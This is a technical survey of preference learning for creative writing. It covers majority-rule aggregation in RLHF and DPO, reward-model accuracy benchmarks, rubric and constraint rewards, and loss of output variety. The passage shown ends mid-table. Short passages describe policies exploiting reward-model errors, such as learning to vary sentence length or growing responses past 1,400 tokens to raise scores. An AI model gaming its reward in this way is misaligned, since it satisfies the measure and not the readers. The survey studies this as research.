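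Another experiment is weaker evidence that one policy cannot satisfy groups that disagree. In it, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but ignored length. The two preferences did not conflict, because a review can be both positive and short and each group was indifferent to what the other wanted. The alternative method satisfied both groups with one policy, so ordinary RLHF failed because of how it combined the raters' preferences.

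### When is majority rule good enough?

If a model can give only one answer and can't tell who is asking, there are good reasons to follow the majority. In the divided crowd, a policy that always rhymes gives 60% of people the poem they prefer. A proportional policy, which writes 60% rhymed poems and 40% unrhymed, is fairer to Tom but satisfies only 52% of people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because many get the poem meant for someone else. If everyone cares equally, majority rule also gives the highest average utility.

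The argument weakens when people can ask for a second draft. With two drafts from the proportional policy, 76% of people see at least one poem of the kind they prefer. The figure falls to 61% for the policy that rhymes 98% of the time, because its second draft is nearly always the same kind as its first. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that Nash learning can have the same problem. It gives the best guarantee for a single response, but its policy may produce only the majority's favourite, in which case more samples don't help.

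It also matters whether the same people always lose. Suppose a model follows the majority on ten questions of taste, each with a 60% majority. If the majorities are unrelated, people get their way on six of the ten on average, and hardly anyone loses every time. If the same 60% form the majority on every question, the other 40% never get their way. Majority rule is much easier to defend for unrelated choices about style than for questions that always divide people into the same groups.

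Most raters may also prefer something that most users don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't reflect society's preferences. If 60% of raters vote for rhyme but only 45% of users like it, the trained policy will still nearly always rhyme.

When disagreement comes from mistakes, the case for following the majority is stronger. In the careless crowd, where everyone slightly prefers rhyme, turning a 60% vote into 98% rhymed poems corrects the errors. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may explain why their method worked best at a setting between ordinary DPO and full proportional representation. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, HH-RLHF, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this to random noise.

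For the divided crowd, the same calculation overrules 40% of the people, and the pooled labels don't reveal which crowd produced them. Even random variation can be worth keeping. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. People have no strong preference between them, so raters choose almost at random, but a small β can turn a slight imbalance in those choices into a model that almost always uses the same word.

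## Can a reward model judge subjective work well enough to train on?

A reward model trained on suitable labels can predict, well above chance, which of two stories readers will prefer. In one experiment, a more accurate judge led to stories that people preferred. But general-purpose reward models often do little better than guessing on creative writing. Their errors matter most in online training, because it keeps producing text no rater has seen.

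### A benchmark with no obvious mistakes to spot

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source research community M-A-P, tests whether reward models can recognise the better written of two responses when neither contains an obvious mistake. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs from 51 kinds of writing, including poems, film scripts and product manuals.

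Two writing instructors outlined the tasks, and 20 language models wrote five responses to each. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable work and 3 for work creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length.

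The length check was probably loose, because some pairs contain responses of very different lengths. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for preferred English responses and 593 for rejected ones, so the length differences within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least 1,200.

The correct answer on this benchmark is the response that at least two of three annotators preferred when applying a shared rubric. Their training included discussing disagreements over 50 practice examples, which brings standards closer together. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one standard of originality, style and emotional effect, and is little help in studying tastes like Ines's and Tom's. If three members of the divided crowd voted on the rain poems, the rhymed one would win 65% of the time. Even a reward model that always picked the true majority's preference would be marked wrong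 on the other 35% of such pairs.

The team tested three kinds of judge. Scalar reward models, the standard kind, give each response one score. Generative reward models are language models trained to write out reasons before giving a verdict. The third kind was general-purpose language models with no special training as judges.

| Kind of judge | Models tested | Mean accuracy, both languages | Best result |
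|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
| Generative reward model | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% (English) |
| General-purpose language model | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |

The paper compares 52.7% with 81.8%, but the higher figure comes from a single generative model in one language. The mean scores of the generative and scalar models differ by 12 points. The written reasoning may not explain that gap, because the models also had different training data. AceMath, one of the scalar models, was designed for mathematics. Its English scores match those of another scalar model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before answering, scored only 48.1% in English.

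Accuracy also varied widely between genres. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But most of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were apparently only about eleven such pairs, and AceMath got two right. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance, because thirteen of the fourteen general-purpose judges scored below 50%. Three of them scored 17.4%, apparently four pairs out of 23. A judge that far below chance usually prefers the writing that annotators rejected, so training on its verdicts would push a policy toward that writing.

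### Labels from upvotes and from other models

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) took their labels from a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt and readers vote for them. They paired stories whose vote totals differed by at least 25%. The story with more votes also had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had longer to collect them. They then removed pairs until the winner was the longer story in half of them.

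In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of four stories in each of 1,133 sets. In 509 sets, a human wrote one of the stories, and annotators confirmed that it was the best. The team dropped 91 other sets where annotators were unsure. For most of the remaining sets, four language models voted on the ranking and annotators checked it. When the models disagreed strongly, annotators ranked the stories themselves.

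| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench | StoryAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,800 pairs | 2,480 pairs | 1,133 sets of four |
| Source of labels | Trained annotators | Reddit votes | Language models and annotators |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Best existing model | 81.8% (English) | 73% | 66.3% |
| Best model trained by the team | None | 78% | 75.0% |

The StoryAlign figures measure how often a model picks the best of four stories, which is harder than picking the better of two. If the best story is ahead of the other three by the same margin and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, 75.0% accuracy among four corresponds to about 90% in pairs. But language models supplied many of the labels, which may make the test easier for other language models.

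On LitBench, the best scalar and generative reward models both reached 78% accuracy after training on 43,827 pairs. Training the generative model to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy to 72%. On *RMGAP (2026)*, a benchmark of varied preferences, a scalar model led on writing with 67.7%, compared with 62.4% for a generative one. The advantage of generative models in *Beyond Correctness* therefore doesn't always hold. With tens of thousands of relevant labels, a scalar model may work well without written reasoning.

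High accuracy on human-written stories doesn't guarantee high accuracy on machine-written ones, which are what a policy produces during training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their scalar model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When people compared these two stories, they chose the one it scored higher only 56.4% of the time. Disagreement among the readers may explain part of the drop from the 78% figure, which is for human-written stories with clearly different vote totals.

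### How much do readers agree with each other?

Researchers often report agreement as Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation (2026)*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, for a κ of 0.43. Agreement was highest on law (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35).

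The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That limit is correct only if, on every pair, the experts either all agree or split evenly. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, the split is about 83 to 17, since 0.83² + 0.17² is roughly 0.71. A judge that always sided with the majority would then match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

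Agreement on fiction varies widely between studies. In *Rubric Curriculum RL (2026)*, experts who compared 500 pairs of stories had a κ of 0.55, and any two of them agreed on 77–85% of pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? (2026)*, agreement was barely above 50%. One annotator preferred stories by reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another mostly preferred the alternatives. The annotators apparently weighted the same qualities differently, so each one's choices were still coherent. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation (2026)* likewise treats disagreement as a normal part of creative evaluation rather than as labelling noise.

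A reward model for the second group of readers could be wrong about what half of them prefer, even if it learned everything in the pooled labels.

### How accurate does a judge need to be?

An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose for the moment that every response has one true quality, and that quality and the judge's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The judge then orders a random pair correctly with probability

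$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The response that the judge ranks highest out of 16 has an expected quality $1.77\rho$ standard deviations above average. The table shows this value for some of the accuracies in this section.

| Accuracy in pairs | Correlation with true quality | Gain from picking the best of 16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 68.3% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
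| 78% | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 |

A judge with 68.3% accuracy produces over half the gain of a perfect one, while the average scalar model from WritingPreferenceBench produces almost none. Real gains are probably smaller, because benchmarks tend to leave out close pairs. The calculation also treats the judge's errors as random and does not account for over-optimisation.

### A judge that explains its choice

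Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a generative judge at Alibaba to compare two continuations of a story. They started with over 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and verdict for each pair, once in each order. The team kept about 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained the judge to reproduce the analyses. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on new pairs where several language models agreed. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

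On 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest version of the generative judge reached 68.3% accuracy. A scalar model of the same size got 54.1%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the better of two commercial judges, got 62.0%. The generative judge was also trained on Gemini's analyses, so some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from being generative.

The judge compares pairs, but GRPO needs a reward for each response. Li and colleagues therefore pick one response from each group at random as a reference. Every other response gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. In a group of five rain poems, if three of the other four beat the reference and one loses, GRPO turns their rewards into advantages of 0.58 for each winner and −1.73 for the loser. If the reference is the best poem, all four get −1 and the group provides no signal. Over many draws,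 a poem that beats 80% of the policy's other poems earns an average reward of 0.6.

Annotators compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts. The trained policy won 72.4% of comparisons with its starting model and 59.1% of those with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When only the judge differed, the policy trained with the generative judge beat the one trained with the scalar model 62.7% of the time. Training with the more accurate judge therefore produced better stories, at least by these annotators' standards.

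*UniCreative (2026)* describes a judge that writes criteria for each request before comparing two texts. The method in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation (2026)* splits each group into random pairs and shows every pair to the judge in both orders. It discards contradictory verdicts as ties and gives the largest reward to the shortest winner, which counters the usual drift towards long answers.

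A generative judge still has to apply one taste to every reader if its prompt doesn't describe the reader. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models (2026)*, for example, prompts its judge to compare stories only on which reply better fulfils the instruction, so Ines and Tom would get the same verdict.

### Separating taste from checkable instructions

Creative requests often contain requirements that a program or a language model can check, such as a word limit. A reward model that gives writing a single score can rate a response highly even if it breaks these requirements. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent combine such a model, trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, with a checker that passes a response only if it meets every requirement.

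They subtract a penalty $\delta$ from the score of each response that fails. The penalty must be large enough to put every failing response below the group's average:

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ is the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the failing responses, and $\gamma$ is how far below the new average that score must fall. Suppose the prompt asks for four lines. Two poems comply and score 7 and 4, while a five-line poem scores 8. With $\gamma$ = 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. The five-line poem drops from 8 to 4 and the average drops from 6.3 to 5, so GRPO now makes only the four-line poem that scored 7 more likely.

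The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter policy. Claude models judged the two writing benchmarks. WritingBench uses a ten-point scale, and WriteEval measures the win rate against strong reference answers. ComplexBench and IFEval test instruction following.

| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
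| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Plain average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the writing score alone.)

The policy trained on the writing score alone earned the highest writing rewards of any run, but its responses grew to over 1,400 tokens and it followed instructions less well than before training. RLMR avoided this. People preferred it to the writing-score version in 45.5% of comparisons and to the plain-average version in 33.5%, with ties counted separately. The abstract's win rate of 72.75% matches neither figure.

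The checks help only with requirements that a checker can verify. Both of the original rain poems have four lines, so RLMR would rank them by the writing score alone, including any bias in that score.

### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)*, each prompt has its own list, and the reward combines the results. In the simplest version, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1,

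$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)$$

where $c_j$ is the judge's mark on criterion $j$. A mathematics reward is the special case with one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

Later papers differ mainly in how they produce and use the rubric. *Writer-R1 (2026)* gives the writing model the rubric along with the prompt, then scores responses with the same rubric. It separates required qualities from optional stylistic choices, so different approaches can earn full marks. The paper on research reports trains its rubric generator, which reached 65.7%, on human preferences. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)*, cites an experiment in which training with rubrics for open-ended questions and correctness checks for closed ones worked better than either reward alone. That supports adding rubrics to other rewards, but it doesn't show that rubrics capture literary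 taste.

Rubrics make one source of disagreement visible. Suppose Ines and Tom agree that the rhymed poem deserves 0.9 for musicality and 0.3 for restraint, and that the unrhymed one deserves 0.4 for musicality and 0.9 for restraint.

| Weights (musicality, restraint) | Rhymed poem | Unrhymed poem |
|---|---|---|
| Ines: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Tom: 0.3, 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Equal: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

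They agree on every mark but still prefer different poems. Whoever sets the weights decides whose preference wins, and equal weights favour Tom here. Training an ordinary reward model on pooled labels involves the same decision but hides it.

People may also disagree about whether a story meets a given criterion. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models (2026)* collects results from experts who applied pass/fail tests to stories. Their agreement was fairly high on theme (κ = 0.66) but much lower on character (0.31) and coherence (0.27). Splitting quality into criteria therefore helps most where experts already share a standard.

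### What the judge's errors do to PPO, GRPO and DPO

With PPO and GRPO, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Xia and colleagues found a likely example in their own reward model, which selected stories that mixed very short and very long sentences even more than the reference stories did. It may have learned to treat uneven sentence length as a sign of human writing. This does little harm when the model picks among 16 finished stories, but a policy trained against it could learn to vary sentence length even when that doesn't improve the story.

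Offline DPO can train directly on the screenwriters' choices, with no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it inherits the faults of its labels. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, the longer story was preferred in 65% of their pairs, so DPO could have taught the model to write longer stories. DPO also gets no feedback on kinds of stories that the pairs don't contain.

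In Shi and colleagues' theory, DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too weak. Near-chance scores on WritingPreferenceBench don't establish that condition, because those reward models had learned from other data, and the same type of model reached 78% on LitBench after suitable training. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that the gap between scalar and generative judges challenges DPO, but it doesn't test a DPO model. DPO's implicit reward is also a single score without written reasons, so it might have the same weakness as scalar judges.

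DPO would lose its theoretical advantage if the judge represented the true reward, assuming there is one, and stayed accurate on the policy's new text. The 62.7% win rate at Alibaba shows that online training benefits from a better judge. It doesn't show whether online training then outperforms DPO, because neither Li and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues included a DPO baseline.

A better judge could also help DPO, which can use the judge's verdicts on pairs directly, without the random reference that GRPO needs. A test would train one model on the screenwriters' pairs with offline DPO, then train copies with online DPO and GRPO using the same generative judge. Readers whose choices did not train the judge should compare the stories.

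## What does each method do to creativity and variety?

A judge that scores stories one at a time rates sixteen near-copies of a good story as highly as sixteen different good stories. PPO, GRPO and DPO usually improve individual texts but tend to make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. In one family of models that researchers tracked through each training stage, the fine-tuning data affected this loss of variety at least as much as the later training methods did. On one small creative task, online DPO ended with less than half the variety of offline DPO.

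### What counts as creativity, and how to measure it

Researchers use "creativity" for several properties that can move in opposite directions. One is the quality of a single text, which readers or a judge model assess by comparing it with another. A second is variety across samples, such as how much sixteen poems from the same prompt differ. A third is variety across prompts, which is separate because a model may write quite different poems about rain and still open its poems about rain, grief and trains with the same phrase. A fourth is novelty, or distance from texts that already exist.

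*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) combines these properties by defining a response as creative if it is good and far from a reference set of responses to the same prompt. A system is creative if it reliably produces such responses and they differ from one another. This definition measures novelty relative to what the model usually writes, since novelty across human history is nearly impossible to check. A model could therefore score well with a poem much like one from 1910.

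For variety across samples, some benchmarks use a classifier that groups responses with the same meaning and then count the groups. Other measures turn each text into a vector (an embedding) and average the distance between pairs, with 0 for identical texts. The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different responses, or modes:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

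The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of samples. Suppose a model writes sixteen rain poems, eight copies of the rhymed one and eight of the unrhymed one, and the two poems have zero similarity. The two nonzero $\lambda_i$ are both 0.5, and the score is 2. With fifteen copies of one poem and one of the other, the score is 1.26.

These measures show how much variety is left but not which kinds, so a model could keep a high score after losing every style Tom likes.

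### Where variety disappears during training

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that PPO made summaries less varied within and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

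*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covers more stages of training. It compares thirteen versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage. Each version wrote sixteen responses per prompt on fifteen tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The table shows how the average distance between embeddings changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

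| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Think models learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, and their variety fell by 62%. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with 2.2 million examples from more sources. This second round recovered 24 percentage points, leaving a net fall of 38%. DPO then reduced variety by almost exactly the 24 points that the broader data had restored.

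The same method can have very different effects on variety. DPO removed 37% of the Instruct model's remaining variety but only 11% of the Think model's. On three mathematics and coding tasks, it made the Think model slightly more varied. The two models were also trained on different preference pairs, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the table doesn't compare DPO with PPO trained on a preference reward model. The small changes in the fourth column are therefore weak evidence about what PPO would do to stories.

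On story prompts, the base model produced 6.9 effective modes. The finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. In the Think model, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories used more varied wording for more similar content. RL-Zero, which skipped fine-tuning and DPO, kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

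Some of the lost variety may have been bad stories. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues excluded bad outputs by measuring variety among correct answers only. After this correction, about 83% of the loss remained on instruction following, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a coding test. Making the same correction for stories would require deciding which ones are good. The judge was also a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and its judgments of quality may not be definitive. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by West and Potts in which base models did better than aligned ones on tasks that demand unpredictable output, including creative writing.

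Changing how the finished model answers did little to restore variety. The Think models normally write out their reasoning before answering, and suppressing that reasoning raised the distance between stories by only 0.046. Training had already put most of the probability on a few kinds of story.

### Why the shared objective favours a few answers

PPO and DPO aim at the same optimal policy, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this policy often has a single peak. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the optimum satisfies

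$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

When β is small, the last term turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability, as it did with the 60–40 vote for rhyme.

Equal rewards don't restore variety either, because the last term is then zero and the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the equally rewarded outputs. Suppose the reference model writes rhymed poems 30% of the time, haiku 1% and weak poems the other 69%, and the reward model scores rhymed poems and haiku equally and weak poems lower. As β falls, the weak poems disappear and the policy approaches 97% rhymed poems and 3% haiku, because lowering β doesn't change the 30-to-1 ratio between them.

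GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a KL divergence serves as a penalty in reinforcement learning, the optimal policy can concentrate on a narrow set of responses whichever direction the divergence takes. Many researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction. The usual "reverse" KL averages over the policy's own responses and has a reputation for settling on one peak, while the "forward" KL averages over the reference model's responses and is supposed to cover all the peaks.

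Removing the KL penalty isn't a general solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward by itself drives a policy towards a few outcomes, even when others are about as good. RL-Zero seems to contradict this because it had no KL penalty and stayed varied, but its rewards covered mathematics, code and instructions, so little in its training favoured one story over another. On coding tasks, the version trained on code kept 90% of the base model's variety, while the version trained with general rewards kept 100%.

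Raters' habits can also make a model's responses less varied. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model gives high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn this preference for conventional responses, and so would a model trained with DPO.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Two responses become equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one gets an extra reward of

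$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{common response})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rare response})}$$

In the example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × log 30 = 0.34 makes haiku as frequent as rhymed poems. MARA gives such bonuses only to responses that are already good. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it increases variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

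### How the two methods narrow output along the way

A shared optimum doesn't mean that two methods lose variety in the same way, because real training stops short of it. For DPO, Karouzos and colleagues point to work on an imbalance in the gradient, which suppresses rejected responses. The loss for one pair changes with the two probabilities at the rates

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

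where $w$ is the weight that DPO gives the pair. Say the preferred poem has a probability of 0.03 and the rejected one 0.001. Taking a small amount of probability from the rejected poem then reduces the loss thirty times as much as adding the same amount to the preferred one. DPO can therefore keep pushing down a style that is already rare. In creative writing the rejected poem may be perfectly good, and the probability it loses can go to text that neither rater saw.

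Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about DPO. They study problems with several correct solutions, using an objective that rewards variety little or not at all. In their equations, DPO evens out the probabilities of the correct solutions, while GRPO leaves their ratios unchanged. But under GRPO, those ratios can still drift by chance. If a style has a 1% probability and the policy writes eight responses per prompt, 92% of the groups don't contain that style. Random fluctuations can then eliminate it even though its reward is as high as any other's.

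The evening-out effect applies when every pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one. In a dataset of taste judgments, many pairs contain two good poems, and DPO treats one of them as the wrong answer. The result for mathematics is therefore weak evidence about poems.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used offline and online DPO to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same creative task, inventing a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A program gave a reward of 1 to any answer in the required format and 0 to the rest. After training, each model answered 10,000 times, and the team measured variety by dividing the number of different values by the number of valid answers.

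| Training | Average variety | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because the starting model gave fewer than half as many valid answers, and the share of unique values falls as a sample grows. The comparison between offline and online DPO doesn't have this problem. Online training clearly reduced variety, since the online model produced about 850 different values per attribute from almost 10,000 valid answers, while the starting model produced about 1,100 from roughly 4,550.

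A feedback loop is a likely cause of this narrowing. Once the policy writes fewer different names, its next training pairs contain fewer names too, while offline pairs stay as varied as they were at the start. The reward didn't cause the narrowing directly, because every valid person earned the same reward. With equal rewards, the shared objective would have kept the starting model's proportions among those people, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theory predicts that DPO would make those proportions more equal.

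The task had only one prompt and a reward that didn't involve taste, and both versions used the DPO loss. The result suggests that fresh responses can make variety decline faster, but it doesn't establish how PPO and offline DPO would compare on stories.

### A million poems, and the opposite fault

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) measured repetition across prompts in 1.1 million poems, written by 16 open models in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One version of GPT-OSS used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

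To compare two poems, they counted the content words (leaving out words such as "the") that both poems contain and divided by the number that either contains. In their example, two models from different families each wrote a haiku about prison. One begins "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine". The two poems share three of nineteen content words, for a score of 0.16. Haiku, the most repetitive form, also averaged 0.16, while couplets averaged 0.08.

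The models could produce more varied rhymes than they usually did. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of all rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published poems by people, the figure was 12%. The models' collection was larger, which probably exaggerates this contrast, because a larger collection contains more rare rhymes and so has more pairs in its top 1%. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether DPO, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning caused the repetition.

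Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two samples for the same prompt match. The ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the people it should imitate is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it is too varied. For example, a policy that rhymes 98% of the time has a collision probability of 0.96. The divided crowd, with its 60–40 split, has 0.52, so the ratio is 1.85.

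In their experiments with survey answers, three of four models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming solutions, which they compared by structural similarity, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human examples brought the typical ratio towards 1 from both sides. A bound explains why. For people's distribution $p$, the model's distribution $q$ and their collision probabilities $C$,

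$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the right-hand side of the bound, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also match their variety. The experiments didn't include creative writing, but the bound applies to any text. It is also consistent with the results for the Think models, which imitated two narrow teachers and became narrow themselves. Adding more preference pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will match people's variety, because PPO and DPO optimize toward a policy that is usually less varied than the raters.

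### Choosing and weighting pairs for DPO

Ordinary pair selection takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in a group. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method from the persona experiment, keeps the DPO loss but chooses pairs differently. It sets a threshold ρ, a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Responses within that distance of the highest score count as good, and those within that distance of the lowest count as bad. DivPO prefers the rarest good response and rejects the most common bad one.

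| Rain poem | Score | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Polished rhyme | 10 | Common |
| Free verse | 8 | Rare |
| Clichéd rhyme | 2 | Very common |
| Garbled lines | 0 | Rare |

DPO would train the model to prefer the polished rhyme to the garbled lines. With ρ at 30%, DivPO trains it to prefer free verse to the clichéd rhyme. DivPO can measure a response's rarity by its probability under the model, by word frequency or with a judge model.

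On the persona task, the word-frequency version of DivPO reached an average variety of 45.0% offline and 54.1% online. Training on fresh responses made DivPO more varied, although it had made ordinary DPO less varied. This happened because responses that became common under DivPO were no longer preferred.

For stories, the trained model supplied five keywords and the original Llama model turned them into a paragraph, sixteen times per title. All versions in this table were trained offline.

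| Method for the keywords | Unique words | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

The paper's headline figure of 74.6% more story diversity than DPO refers to the keyword lists at ρ = 30%. In the stories themselves, the gain at that setting was 15%, and the score was 2% lower.

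In Diversified DPO, Chung and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs unchanged but multiply each pair's loss by the preferred response's deviation, which is its average distance from other responses to the same prompt. The trained models wrote stories about as varied as human stories from a Reddit writing forum, with quality comparable to that of leading chat models.

Training with such weights still amplifies small majorities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the rhymed poem, with a deviation of 0.3, and 40% prefer the unrhymed one, with a deviation of 0.6. The weighted votes are 0.18 and 0.24, so the unrhymed poem wins, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes it 95% of the time. Variety would improve only if the weights happened to cancel the majority almost exactly. In real data the effect is spread across many different responses, which may weaken it.

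### Rewarding variety during online training

Online training can adjust the reward as the policy changes. In Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a classifier sorts the responses in each GRPO group by meaning. Each response then earns

$$r_{\text{DARLING}} = r(x,y) \times (\text{share of the other responses that differ from } y)$$

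Suppose the reward model gives every rhymed poem 9 and every unrhymed poem 6, and the classifier treats each kind as one idea. If a share $p$ of a large group rhymes, the reward is about $9(1-p)$ for a rhymed poem and about $6p$ for an unrhymed one. These are equal at $p = 0.6$, with unrhymed poems getting more above that share and rhymed poems getting more below it. Without a KL penalty, training therefore settles at 60% rhymed poems, while plain GRPO would move towards 100%.

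The balance depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every score would move the balance to 51%, even though the original and shifted scores are equivalent in Bradley–Terry training. A developer who multiplies rewards therefore has to choose the zero point deliberately.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used language models to judge quality. The last column counts answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, which tests how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

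| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative prompts | EQ-Bench, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
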